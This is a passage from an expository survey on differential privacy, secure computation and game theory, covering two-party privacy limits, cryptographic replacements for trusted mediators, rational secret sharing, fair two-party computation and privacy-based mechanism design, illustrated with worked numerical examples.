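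Differential privacy instead compares what Abe concludes with Bea's data and without them. Kasiviswanathan and Smith, who trace this reading to Dwork and McSherry, let Abe start with any beliefs about the whole dataset. They compare his conclusions from the real output with those he would draw from it if he knew that the curator had replaced Bea's entry with a fixed default value. For an ε-differentially private rule, the probabilities he gives to any event in the two cases differ by at most e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1 this bound is about 0.105. At ε = ln 3 it is 2, which is no limit because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

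For a yes/no secret, the definition gives a sharper limit. Abe's odds that Bea's answer is yes are within a factor of e^ε of what they would have been if the curator had counted her as a "no" regardless of her answer. For the three friends, the other two answers alone could multiply his odds by 9, raising his estimate from 0.3 to 0.79. Including Bea's true answer raises the maximum factor to 27 and the estimate to 0.92. Her own answer therefore accounts for a factor of 3, and the factor of 9 would be possible even if she stayed out of the count.

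The table's limits on Abe's posterior are of the stricter kind, which compares his beliefs before and after he sees the output. They hold if he hears only Bea's randomized answer. For a noisy total, they also hold if he already knows everyone else's type or believes that people's types are independent. The limits that compare his beliefs with and without Bea's data hold without these conditions. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) applies this second comparison to the 2020 US census and allows for an attacker who believes that people's records are related.

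Dwork and Roth describe differential privacy as a promise to the person whose data are used: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise". This is accurate only when ε is small. If Bea has a 1% chance of some misfortune when her data are left out, including them could raise it to as much as 1.1% at ε = 0.1, but 3% at ε = ln 3.

### Deciding what to compute and how

The distinction between what to compute and how to compute it comes from *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011).

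| | Secure computation | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Everything about the inputs that the output does not reveal | Each person's data, by limiting their effect on the output |
| Against whom | Participants, in coalitions up to a stated size | Anyone who sees the output, whatever else they know |
| Exactness | The output can be exact | The output must be partly random |
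| Computing power of the attacker | Unlimited if enough participants are honest; otherwise usually limited | Unlimited, if a trusted curator adds the noise |
| Repetition | Each run is secure, but the outputs together may reveal everything | The ε values add up to an overall limit |
| Choice of inputs | An attacker can pick the most revealing input | The limit holds for every input, though false ones still distort the result |

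The row on inputs applies to the office-move example, in which Bea entered a false 1 to learn Abe's answer. If the protocol flips the result with probability 1/4, she can still enter a false 1, but a prior of 0.5 about his answer rises to 0.75 at most.

Neither guarantee implies the other. A secure protocol for the exact total is not differentially private. If employees pin their randomized answers to a noticeboard, the procedure is differentially private but not a secure computation of the total, because everyone can see the separate answers. Beimel and colleagues point out that secure computation must hide some differences that differential privacy allows a procedure to reveal. Suppose the employees looking are either Bea and Dana or Bea and Carl. The total is 2 in both cases, so a secure protocol for the total must reveal nothing about which pair it is. But the cases differ in two people's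 data, so differential privacy with ε = ln 3 allows the probability of what an observer sees to differ between them by a factor of up to 9.

*On the Geometry of Two-Party Differentially-Private Protocols*, by Goyal, Mironov and colleagues, distinguishes the two by whether the output or the protection is chosen first. With secure computation, people choose an accurate output and then protect the inputs as well as that output allows. With differential privacy, they fix the protection and then look for the most accurate output that protection allows.

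A secure protocol can provide both protections by computing a differentially private function, including its noise. In games where each player gets a separate output, designers often use joint differential privacy, a variant that restricts only what the other players see.

### A noisy AND

Suppose Abe and Bea want the AND of their two answers about the office move, with ε = ln 3 for each. A trusted party could compute the AND and flip it with probability 1/4, making the result correct 75% of the time. No method can guarantee higher accuracy at this ε.

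A secure protocol can replace the trusted party, but neither player must learn whether it flipped the result, since a player who knew could undo the flip. One solution is for each player to enter two random bits along with their answer. The protocol flips the result if Abe's first bit differs from Bea's first and his second differs from her second. This happens with probability 1/4 as long as at least one player's bits are random, and neither player can tell from their own bits whether it has happened.

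Without secure computation, each player could announce a randomized response, and both could take the AND of the two announcements. If both true answers are 1, the result is right only when both announcements are true, which has probability 3/4 × 3/4, or about 56%. Goyal and colleagues found a better method that also uses only announcements. Each player announces 0, 1 or a third symbol, which makes the result 1 whatever the other player announces. A player who holds a 1 announces 0, 1 and the third symbol with probabilities 4/16, 9/16 and 3/16, and a player who holds a 0 announces them with probabilities 12/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Every announcement is therefore three times as likely from one type of player as from the other.

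| True answers | Secure noisy AND | AND of two randomized responses | Method with a third symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 75% | 56% | 66% |
| One 1, one 0 | 75% | 81% | 66% |
| Both 0 | 75% | 94% | 84% |

Randomized response does better than the secure protocol when at least one answer is 0, so the comparison depends on which cases matter. Goyal and colleagues judge each method by its worst case. They proved that no method can beat 42/64 (about 66%) if the players may have unlimited computing power.

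The secure version also reveals less. If Bea enters 0, the probabilities of the result don't depend on Abe's input, so she learns nothing about it. With randomized responses, she always hears his announcement, which changes her odds on his input by a factor of 3.

### Computational differential privacy

The table doesn't show that the 75% for the secure noisy AND depends on a cryptographic assumption. Two players cannot compute an AND securely against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so Abe could in principle work out more from the messages than ε allows, although no feasible amount of computing would let him do it.

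Computational differential privacy allows for this by requiring the e^ε limit to hold, apart from a negligible error, only for tests that a computer could run in a feasible time. Meisingseth and Rechberger compare several versions. The weakest requires only this, while a stronger one requires what the attacker sees to be indistinguishable, by any feasible test, from the output of a rule that is differentially private in the ordinary sense. The strictest versions require a secure protocol for such a rule, so they also limit how far a cheater can influence the result. They can be awkward in practice. For example, one requires the protocol to reproduce the rule's probabilities exactly in a fixed amount of time, which is impossible for Laplace noise.

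When a single curator holds all the data, computational differential privacy seldom helps. In 2023 Ghazi and colleagues found a task that only the computational version makes possible, but the task was specially built and their proof relies on unusual assumptions. Meisingseth and Rechberger know of no practically relevant task for which the choice between the weakest version and the stronger one matters.

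### The price of having no curator

For two players the difference is much larger. *The limits of two-party differential privacy* (McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, 2010) considers two players, Abe and Bea, who each answer the same n yes/no questions and want to know on how many they disagree, with ε applying to each answer separately. A trusted curator could add Laplace noise to the true number, and the typical error would not depend on n. Without a curator, and with no limit on computing power, every differentially private protocol has an error of at least √n, give or take a logarithmic factor.

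Randomized response comes close to this limit. With 10,000 questions and ε = ln 3, the estimated number of disagreements has a standard deviation of about 194, compared with 1.3 for the curator.

The proof starts with two players whose answers are random and independent. The answers remain independent given the messages the players exchange, because each message depends only on one player's answers and on what both have already seen. Differential privacy also keeps each answer hard to predict, even for someone who has seen the messages and knows that player's other answers. McGregor and colleagues count the questions to which both players said yes, divide by a number close to √n, and show that the remainder is almost equally likely to take any value. A player who could estimate the count much more closely than √n could predict the remainder, so no such estimate is possible. The number of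 disagreements is just as hard to estimate, because players who share noisy totals of their yeses can estimate either count from the other.

They also built an artificial function for which the error grows in proportion to n, although changing one answer changes its value by at most 1. The 2010 paper claimed that this also held for (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but the proof contained a mistake. In the corrected version, McGregor, Mironov and colleagues (2011) claim it only for δ = 0. According to Meisingseth and Rechberger's survey, it is still an open problem how large the gap between ordinary and computational differential privacy can be for two players.

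Goyal and colleagues proved that for any yes/no function that depends on both players' inputs, a differentially private protocol between the two players is always less accurate than a trusted curator could be. Any such function contains either an AND or an XOR (which is 1 when the two inputs differ). At ε = ln 3, a trusted curator would reach 75% accuracy for either. Without one, the limit is 66% for AND and 62.5% for XOR, which randomized response achieves.

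Researchers have also asked which cryptographic assumptions two players need to close these gaps. The relevant ones, from weakest to strongest, are the existence of one-way functions, key agreement, and oblivious transfer. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Key agreement lets two strangers settle on a shared secret over a public line. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one of their choice, without learning the other or revealing which one they chose. Two players can use oblivious transfer to compute any function securely, so it is enough to close every gap.

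According to Meisingseth and Rechberger, any real improvement on 62.5% for XOR already requires oblivious transfer. For AND, getting above 66% requires at least one-way functions and reaching 75% requires at least key agreement, but nobody has shown that these are sufficient. For the inner product, which is equivalent to counting disagreements, they list key agreement as the strongest known requirement. Haitner, Mazor and colleagues (2025) have since raised that requirement for accurate protocols, proving in *Mildly Accurate Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer* that any protocol with an error of at most about n^(1/6) can be turned into oblivious transfer. With a million questions, n^(1/6) is 10 and √n is 1,000, so the result does not cover errors between about 10 and 1,000.

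Groups of three or more can avoid cryptographic assumptions if most members are honest. Bea, Carl and Dana could use secure computation to generate the noise jointly and add it to their total, and the result would be as accurate as a curator's. Beimel and colleagues put the number of messages this takes at about n × t for n people and coalitions of up to t. With coalitions of up to 400, 1,000 employees would need around 400,000 messages, compared with 1,000 for randomized response. Beimel and colleagues also proved that protocols with far fewer messages than n × t can't get the error much below √n unless they run for many rounds.

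An assumption about the attacker's computing power also avoids this limit. In a protocol that Beimel and colleagues describe, each employee adds a little noise to their own answer, encrypts it and sends it to one colleague, who adds up the encrypted numbers without being able to read them. The total can be decrypted only if everyone cooperates. The protocol takes a few rounds and a number of messages proportional to n, and the error grows only with the logarithm of n.

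## Replacing a trusted mediator with a cryptographic protocol

Secure computation lets people calculate something together without a trusted party. Players in a game may need a trusted party for another purpose, such as giving each driver private advice in the game of chicken. Dodis and Rabin examine when a protocol can replace the trusted party there too. Such a protocol must keep the advice as private as a mediator would, and give neither driver a reason to quit halfway, lie or ignore the result.

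Call the drivers Carl and Dana. Each cell of the table gives Carl's payoff and then Dana's.

| | Dana swerves | Dana drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Carl swerves | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Carl drives on | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks one of the three outcomes that avoid a crash, with equal chances, and privately advises each player on their own move. This gives each player an average payoff of 10/3. If they instead tossed a coin in public to decide who should swerve, each would average 3, so private advice gains each player 1/3.

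Private advice can also leave players worse off. Suppose the mediator's draw includes the crash but not the outcome in which both drivers swerve. The drivers then average 2, less than the 2.5 they would get by each tossing a private coin, yet neither gains by disobeying. If Dana is advised to drive on, she thinks Carl is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so both of her moves are worth 2.5. If she is advised to swerve, she knows that Carl will drive on, so she gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving on. A protocol can imitate this mediator as easily as the helpful one, so the players have to agree beforehand on which draw to use.

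### When everyone is sure to get the result

The players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages before the game and then playing it as usual. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to anything. Here the players use them to run a secure protocol that makes the mediator's random draw and gives each player only their own move.

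Dodis and Rabin state the main theorem for coalitions. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can change its behaviour in a way that benefits even one member. If the mediator's advice forms a k-resilient correlated equilibrium, and a protocol computes that advice securely against k malicious players with guaranteed output delivery, then running the protocol and following its advice is a k-resilient Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs as with the mediator.

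The proof uses the definition of security, under which any effect a coalition achieves during a secure protocol could also be achieved in the ideal model. If the honest players are sure to get their outputs, the coalition's only options in the ideal model are to enter false types or to enter nothing. Its members could have done either with the mediator, and could also have ignored her advice. None of these deviations would have benefited them in the game with the mediator, so deviating from the protocol doesn't benefit them either.

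Many games have no resilient equilibrium. The advice in chicken, for example, is not 2-resilient. If Carl and Dana shared their advice and found that both were told to swerve, they could agree that Dana would drive on, which benefits her. A weaker version of resilience assumes that coalitions can plan together only before the advice arrives. A protocol that replaces the mediator under this assumption has to stop players from signalling to one another while they run it.

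Many protocols are secure only against players with limited computing power, and even those players might guess a key by luck. Dodis and Rabin therefore use a computational equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another strategy that a computer could run in a feasible time. A gain is negligible if it shrinks faster than every power of 1/λ as the key length λ grows.

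The theorem still holds if the protocol is only fair, meaning that a cheat can halt it but then learns nothing either, provided the players exclude the cheat and rerun the protocol with a default entry in that player's place. Without the exclusion, the cheat could halt every attempt and the game would never begin. If there are ten players and a coalition of four, excluding one of the coalition leaves nine players and a coalition of three. This is a smaller share than before, so the protocol remains secure. The excluded player is no better off than someone who refused to report a type to the mediator.

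### Quitting after seeing the advice

Carl and Dana can't rely on either guarantee, because with only two players, one cheat is half of the group. Suppose the protocol gives Dana her advice first. With probability 1/3 she is advised to drive on, which is worth 5 to her, so she lets the protocol finish. With probability 2/3 she is advised to swerve, which is worth only 2.5, so she quits before Carl gets his advice.

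Carl now has to choose a move alone. If he picks as the mediator would have on average, he swerves with probability 2/3 and drives on with probability 1/3. Dana drives on and gets 2/3 × 5 = 10/3. Her overall average is

1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 10/3 = 35/9 ≈ 3.89,

compared with 10/3 if she had followed the protocol. Carl's average falls from 10/3 to 7/9.

Carl can remove the temptation by deciding in advance to drive on if Dana quits. Her best response is then to swerve for a payoff of 1, which is less than the 2.5 that the advice was worth. That 1 is her min-max value, the lowest payoff the other players can force on her when she responds as well as she can.

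The same threat deters a single quitter in any game where the players have no private types. In a correlated equilibrium, Dana's advice is always her best response to how the others will play, so following it gives her the highest payoff she can get against that play. Her min-max value is the most she can get when the others choose the play that is worst for her, so it can't be higher than that payoff. She therefore gains nothing by quitting, whatever advice she sees. If several punishers need to coordinate their moves, they can run another protocol among themselves.

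When players can form coalitions, punishing those who quit can encourage quitting. If punishing Carl would greatly benefit Dana, she can have him quit on purpose while she poses as an honest player. When types are private, the other players may not know what would punish a quitter. Abe could threaten to move Bea to the other office if she quits, but he does not know whether she would mind.

Even without coalitions or types, a player may not believe the threat. Suppose Carl could also wreck his own car to block the road, so that he loses 10 and Dana gets 0. This lowers her min-max value from 1 to 0, but Carl would have no reason to do it once she had quit. Nash equilibrium allows such empty threats because they are never carried out if everyone follows the plan. Dodis and Rabin suggest replacing the min-max punishment with the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the quitter. In chicken, if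 Dana quits, Carl drives on and she swerves, which is each player's best response to the other. This slightly narrows the range of mediators the players can imitate, to those who give each player at least as much as that player's worst Nash equilibrium.

### Why nobody announces their share

In the last step of most secure protocols, the players announce their shares of the result. After that they have nothing left to withhold from one another, so a threat to punish no longer works. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, studied this step on its own. They assumed that each player wants above all to learn the secret, and secondarily wants as few others as possible to learn it.

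*Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) illustrates the problem with heirs who hold shares in the location of a pot of gold. Suppose the heirs are Bea, Carl and Dana, any two shares reveal the location, and those who learn it split gold worth 6 equally. All three decide simultaneously whether to announce their shares. Bea's payoff depends on how many of the others announce theirs.

| Others who announce | Bea announces | Bea withholds |
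|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Withholding is never worse for Bea and is sometimes better, so it weakly dominates announcing. All three announcing is a Nash equilibrium, because none of them can change the result alone. But nobody gains by announcing, and each might do better by keeping quiet. If only Bea and Carl are present, both announcing is not an equilibrium, because Bea can keep quiet and take all 6.

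Spreading the announcements over several rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. If there are ten rounds, nobody fears retaliation in round ten, so nobody announces. Everyone can foresee this, so players lose nothing by withholding in round nine, and the same reasoning continues back to round one. Halpern and Teague proved that cooperation fails in this way for any protocol with a commonly known limit on its length. Their proof repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies, and most of it is spent showing that the strategies needed at each step have not already been deleted. The result also covers joint computation of any non-constant function, and the standard protocols for secure computation all have such a limit.

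How much the impossibility matters depends on how one expects players to reason. Halpern and Teague note that it does not hold for trembling-hand equilibria, a different refinement of Nash equilibrium that requires strategies to withstand small mistakes by the other players.

### Hiding the real round

Players will cooperate in reconstructing a secret if they can't tell in advance which round will reveal it. *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* (Gordon and Katz, 2006) gives a simple method. In each round, a dealer who knows the secret hands out fresh shares. With probability β they are shares of the secret. Otherwise they are shares of a dummy value, which the players will recognize as a dummy once they reconstruct it. A single share looks the same in both cases. The players announce their shares simultaneously. If the value is a dummy, they go on to the next round, but if anyone withheld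 a share, the others stop for good.

Take two players, Bea and Carl, and suppose Carl follows the rules. Let U⁺ be Bea's payoff if she alone learns the secret, U if both learn it, and U⁻ if neither does. If she also follows the rules, the real round comes sooner or later and she gets U. If she withholds her share in some round, then with probability β the round is real and she gets U⁺. With probability 1 − β it is a dummy round, Carl never announces again, and she gets U⁻. She does better by following the rules if

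U > βU⁺ + (1 − β)U⁻.

Subtracting U⁻ from both sides gives U − U⁻ > β(U⁺ − U⁻), so

β < (U − U⁻) / (U⁺ − U⁻).

For the gold, U⁺ = 6, U = 3 and U⁻ = 0, so β must be below 1/2 and the players need more than two rounds on average. A trade secret might be worth 100 to a sole owner but only 5 to each of two competitors. Then β must be below 0.05, and the players need more than 20 rounds on average.

The inequality assumes that Bea can't guess the secret. If the secret were a yes or no, she could withhold her share, guess, and be right half the time even in a dummy round. It also assumes that Carl has a rough idea of her payoffs. If he is unsure, he can choose a smaller β, but the protocol will then take more rounds.

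Halpern and Teague's method uses no dummy values but is slower. Three players each toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability α, and a small secure computation reveals only whether the number of heads is odd. If it is, everyone with heads announces their share. Recovering the secret takes all three shares, so the players succeed only when all three toss heads. When the number is odd, a player with heads knows that the other two tossed either two heads or two tails. With α = 1/4, such a player who withholds a share has a 1/10 chance of learning the secret alone, and the three players need 64 attempts on average to recover it. Gordon and Katz's method with β = 1/10 gives a withholder the same chance and takes 10 attempts on average.

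Halpern and Teague claimed that no method could work for two players. Gordon and Katz found that this claim relied on an unstated assumption that the dealer sends only shares of the real secret. Their two-player method also works without a permanent dealer. The dealer shares the secret once, signing each share to prevent forgery, and in each round the players run a secure computation that turns these shares into new shares of either the secret or a dummy. This computation need not be fair, because one player's new share reveals nothing on its own.

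The random round also discourages coalitions that are too small to recover the secret, because they can't recognize that round either. According to Dodis and Rabin, the players need to know one another's payoffs if coalitions may be large. If coalitions include fewer than half the players, one number derived from the payoffs is enough, and if they include fewer than a third, the players need to know only the order of preferences.

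All these methods require the players to announce their shares simultaneously, because otherwise everyone waits for the others and nobody speaks. Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, later removed this requirement for both two players and larger groups. Ong, Parkes and colleagues, in *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority*, rely instead on a few players who follow instructions whatever their payoffs. They prove that with a small minority of such players, a simple protocol gives everyone the secret with high probability.

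### Breaking the code in a distant round

Replacing the dealer with a secure computation in effect brings back a last round. Kol and Naor (2008), in *Cryptography and Game Theory: Designing Protocols for Exchanging Information*, imagine that each player appears to follow the protocol but also tests, without being detected, one possible key to the messages of the first secure computation in each round. If there are K possible keys, every player will have found the right one by round K, and can then read the secret and quit. Nobody will cooperate in round K, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to round one.

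With a 128-bit key, K is about 3 × 10³⁸, while the heirs would usually finish within a few rounds. The chance of reaching round K is negligible, so the protocol remains a computational equilibrium. Kol and Naor accept this but do not think it is enough to make the protocol stable. Their backward induction is sound, but it would affect what players did only if they trusted one another to reason through 3 × 10³⁸ steps.

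They also found a remedy, a form of encryption with two kinds of public key. Meaningful keys work normally, but a message encrypted with a meaningless key can't be recovered even with unlimited computing power, because the ciphertext contains no information about it. Only somebody with the matching private key can easily tell the two kinds apart. In each round the players generate a new key, broadcast their encrypted shares, and only then jointly reconstruct the private key to see which kind it was. Every key before the last round is meaningless, so a player who broke all the earlier messages would learn nothing from them. If the players can't broadcast simultaneously, the expected length of the protocol grows in proportion to the number of possible results.

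### Fair results for two players

In *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, Groce and Katz use a hidden round to solve the problem that one player sees the result first. They were responding to a 2011 result by Asharov, Canetti and Hazay, who found a case in which no fair protocol between two self-interested players could be correct more than half the time.

In that case, Abe and Bea each hold a random bit and want to learn the XOR of the two, which is 1 if their bits differ. A player gets 1 for being the only one with the right answer, −1 for being the only one with the wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. Groce and Katz point out that such players would have no reason to use a trusted party either. With a trusted party, both are right and get 0. If both guess, each is right half the time and the average payoff is again 0.

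Now suppose that each player gets 1/2 when both are right. With a trusted party each gets 1/2, while a player who walks away and guesses averages only 1/8. Groce and Katz proved that a fair protocol exists whenever players would do worse by walking away from a trusted party and guessing. The result holds for any function and any payoffs under which players first prefer to be right and then prefer the other to be wrong.

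Their protocol starts with a secure computation that prepares a list of results and gives each player half of the information needed to read each one. The computation also picks a secret round. Results from that round on are correct, and earlier ones are dummies that imitate what each player would have guessed alone. The players then take turns sending the missing halves, and Abe always reads his result before Bea reads hers. If one quits, the other uses the last result they read.

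Abe gains by quitting only in the starting round, and he can't tell a dummy from a real result. If he thinks the current round is the starting one with probability a, quitting gives him at most a × 1 + (1 − a) × 1/8. This is less than 1/2 if a is below 3/7, which is the condition on β for payoffs of 1, 1/2 and 1/8. A dummy bit matches the true one half the time, so it is enough if each round has a chance below 3/14 of being the starting one. If the chance is just below 3/14, the correct results begin after about five rounds on average.

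### Which functions players will compute honestly

In the XOR example, Groce and Katz let the players quit but not lie. If Abe could enter the opposite of his bit, he could flip the result to get the right answer, while Bea would believe the wrong one. His payoff would be 1 instead of 1/2, with or without a trusted party. Their theorem also covers players who can lie, but only if they would gain nothing by lying to a trusted party.

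Shoham and Tennenholtz's test for yes/no functions rules out AND. It also rules out parity, the XOR of any number of bits, because any player can lie about their bit and still work out the true result. Dodis and Rabin extend the test to functions with other kinds of output. They call a function reversible if some player can enter a false input and always recover the true result from the announced one, while sometimes misleading the others. They call it dominated if some player has an input that determines the result whatever the others enter, as 0 does for AND. If no player would risk getting the result wrong to mislead the others, players report honestly exactly when the function is neither reversible nor dominated.

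By this definition, the count of employees who are looking for another job is reversible. Bea can enter a 0 instead of her true 1 and add 1 to the total, and she is then the only one who knows the correct count. The same trick works for an average salary. Only people who want the others to be wrong have a reason to use it.

The condition is stricter for coalitions. A majority vote among three players gives no single player a reason to lie, but two players who both hold a 1 already know the result. If the third player holds a 0, the other two can both enter 0 and make that player believe the majority is 0. If a function gives no coalition of up to k players a reason to lie, the replacement theorem applies, so a secure protocol with guaranteed output delivery is a k-resilient equilibrium. For three or more players who act alone, Halpern and Teague randomize which round is the real one, so that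 announcing the shares of the result is no longer weakly dominated.

Halpern and Teague point out that a voter in an election cannot lie about their vote, because the vote is whatever they enter. But when a senator asks colleagues how they intend to vote on a bill, the answers may be false.

When agents can gain by lying, designers can add payments to discourage it. *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (Teranishi, Kogiso and Tanaka, 2025) does this for agents, such as mobile robots, that need to agree on the average of their positions. An agent might misreport to move the average toward the value it prefers. The protocol charges each agent a tax, calculated from the encrypted reports, that offsets nearly all of what it could gain by lying, and the remaining gain shrinks as the protocol runs longer. The agents compute the average without a leader, but the protocol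 still needs a trusted supervisor to hand out random numbers beforehand and check the tax payments afterwards.

### Preserving strategy and privacy together

The replacement theorem preserves the players' intended equilibrium, but the protocol's messages may create new ones. In a sealed-bid auction with an honest auctioneer, bidders in separate rooms can't communicate. In most protocols they send one another random numbers, and members of a cartel can choose numbers that encode their bids. Dodis and Rabin explain that almost any protocol that uses randomness allows such hidden signals, and that preventing them takes physical equipment as well as mathematics.

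Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2011), in *Perfect implementation*, show that the equipment can be simple. They prove that a verifiable mediator can use envelopes and a device that shuffles them to run any mechanism, such as an auction, in which players report something once and a rule determines the outcome. The mediator performs only prescribed actions in public, so everyone can check each step, and never learns anything that should stay private. Players have exactly the same strategic options as in the original mechanism. According to Dodis and Rabin, methods of this kind also work without knowledge of the players' payoffs or of how likely each type is, and give coalitions no extra power.

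For chicken, a few envelopes would be enough. The mediator writes out the three pairs of moves in front of both drivers, seals each move in a small envelope marked with a driver's name, and puts each pair in a larger plain envelope. The device shuffles the three large envelopes, the mediator opens one, and Carl and Dana each take the small envelope with their name on it. The mediator then burns the other two large envelopes unopened in front of everyone, because their contents would reveal which pair was drawn. Drivers with private types would need a more complicated procedure.

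Gordon and Katz object that envelopes and ballot boxes seem hard to use unless the players are in the same place. Players who are far apart have to rely on messages, and game theorists have long studied what messages can achieve even if everyone has unlimited computing power. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) reviews the main results. With two players, cheap talk alone only lets them choose at random among Nash equilibria. Carl and Dana could then average no more than 3 each, so reaching 10/3 by messages alone depends on a limit on their computing power. Larger groups can do much better. Gerardi showed in 2004 that five or more players can use cheap talk to reproduce every correlated equilibrium, without empty threats, if the payoffs and probabilities are all rational numbers.

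These protocols can only produce probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers, because they pick one item from a finite list in which every item is equally likely. A list of three items is enough for chicken, but no finite list gives an outcome a probability of exactly √2/2, about 0.707.

Wang's protocol removes the restriction for five or more players. Three of them split the desired probabilities into a mixture of ordinary fractions. For example, using 3/4 and 1/4 about 91.4% of the time and 1/4 and 3/4 the rest of the time gives probabilities of √2/2 and 1 − √2/2. If the players knew which pair was in use, their expected payoffs would change and they might no longer want to follow their advice, so the three hide the choice behind coded labels. The other two players add up random numbers from everyone to select a label, and pass on coded advice that they can't read. Each player receives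 at least three copies of their advice, so one false copy can't mislead them. Wang also adapts the protocol to games with private types.

The protocol takes a finite number of rounds, but its random numbers are real numbers between 0 and 1, which have infinitely many digits. If players can send only a fixed number of digits, every probability they produce is again a fraction. They could send digits one at a time until the outcome was clear, but nobody could say in advance how long that would take.

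## Using differential privacy to make honest reports nearly optimal

A protocol that replaces a mediator leaves players with the same reasons to lie that they had with the mediator. Differential privacy is one way to weaken those reasons, because it makes the outcome depend very little on any one player's report.

### A limit on the gain from lying

A mechanism is a rule that turns players' reports into an outcome, as an auction does. McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that players have little to gain by lying to a differentially private mechanism.

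Suppose the mechanism is ε-differentially private and Bea's payoff from every outcome lies between 0 and 1. Her expected payoff is the sum, over all outcomes, of the outcome's probability times its payoff. If she lies, no outcome becomes more than e^ε times as likely as when she is honest, so her expected payoff can't grow by more than that factor either. Write H for her expected payoff from honesty and L for her expected payoff from a lie. Then L ≤ e^ε × H, which means that H ≥ e^(−ε) × L, and

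L − H ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) × L ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) ≤ ε.

At ε = 0.1, the most she can gain is 0.095. If her best and worst outcomes are $100,000 apart, that is about $9,500.

The limit holds whatever the other players report, so honesty is approximately a dominant strategy (one that is best regardless of what others do). Pai and Roth stress that it also holds for every possible payoff function at once, so the designer doesn't need to know what Bea wants. The limit weakens gradually as more players lie together, and three who do so can each gain at most 1 − e^(−0.3), or 0.26. The payoffs here depend only on the outcome. A player who also dislikes disclosure itself has a further reason to lie.

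Randomized response shows how small ε must be. Suppose Bea types in her answer, a machine tosses the coins for her, and Abe passes over anyone whose answer comes out as yes. With the same odds as before, typing a false "no" when she is looking cuts her risk of losing the promotion from 3/4 to 1/4. At ε = 0.1, the machine reports the typed answer with probability 0.525, and the same lie cuts her risk from 0.525 to 0.475. The promotion is worth 2 to her, so the lie gains her 0.1, much less than the 1 she loses by lying. But Abe now learns very little, because even with 10,000 employees, his estimate of the share who are looking has a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

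### When lying is the better strategy

Bea had a separate reason not to lie. Without one, she has little incentive to be honest, because differential privacy limits how much she can lose by lying as well as how much she can gain. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, objected that every strategy is therefore approximately dominant, so honesty has no special advantage. In some cases, lying is even the dominant strategy. They also noted that McSherry and Talwar gave no method for choosing ε, although a smaller ε improves incentives and worsens the outcome.

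Their example is a seller of digital goods. Suppose she has 1,000 buyers who each value a film at either $0.60 or $1.10, and she can charge $0.50 or $1.00. She uses McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism, which picks each price with probability proportional to e^(εR/2), where R is the revenue in dollars that the price would raise if the reports were true. If ε is 0.1 and all buyers truthfully report $1.10, R is 1,000 for the high price and 500 for the low one. The odds in favour of the high price are then e^25, or about 72 billion to one.

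A buyer who values the film at $1.10 will buy it at either price, so she wants the low price to be as likely as possible. Reporting $0.60 always makes it slightly more likely and never hurts her. If all the others are honest, she gains by lying, though less than a trillionth of a dollar. If all the buyers reason this way and report $0.60, R falls to 0 for the high price and stays at 500 for the low one, so the seller almost always charges $0.50 and loses half the revenue.

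Nissim and colleagues remedy this by occasionally running a different mechanism, which ignores the reports when choosing the outcome but then requires players to act as if their reports were true. In the example, the seller sometimes picks one of the two prices at random and sells to every buyer who reported a value of at least that price, and to no one else. A buyer who values the film at $1.10 but reported $0.60 then can't buy it when the price is $1.00, so she loses $0.10 half the time, or $0.05 on average. A buyer who values it at $0.60 but reported $1.10 has to pay $1.00 half the time.

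How often the seller needs to use the random price depends on ε. At ε = 0.1, a buyer might gain up to 0.095 by lying under the exponential mechanism, and a penalty of 0.05 under the random price is certain to outweigh this only if the seller uses that price about two thirds of the time. At ε = 0.001, using it 2% of the time is enough. But with 1,000 buyers and ε = 0.001, the exponential mechanism picks the better price only 56% of the time. The seller needs 100,000 buyers to restore the odds of e^25.

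Nissim and colleagues prove that this works in general. As the number of players n grows, the designer can reduce ε and use the punishing mechanism less often, and the expected shortfall from the best outcome shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n). If each player's payoff depends only on their own type and the outcome, honesty is strictly better than any lie, whatever the others do. If it also depends on other players' types, honesty is an ex post equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by lying when the others are honest, even after learning everyone's type.

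Punishment alone would not be enough. Suppose 99 buyers each value the film at either $0.01 or $1.10, the possible prices are $0.01 and $1.00, and the seller charges whichever price raises more, except when it occasionally picks a price at random. If everyone reports $0.01, the price is $0.01. One honest report of $1.10 would raise it to $1.00, because one sale at $1.00 raises more than 99 sales at $0.01. That buyer's gain would drop from $1.09 to $0.10, and the risk of a random price is too small to offset the loss. Differential privacy prevents one report from having such a large effect on the price.

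This remedy works only under certain conditions. No single report can greatly change any option's score. Revenue from selling a single item fails this condition because a change in one bidder's value can move it from zero to the full price. Any two types of player must respond differently to at least one outcome, or the designer can't punish a lie. The number of options must not grow too fast with the number of players, which rules out matching problems, where every possible set of pairs is an option. The designer must also be able to hold people to their reports, which Nissim and colleagues compare to making auction winners pay. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) instead uses payments to make the exponential mechanism exactly truthful while keeping it private.

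### Advice that depends on its recipient

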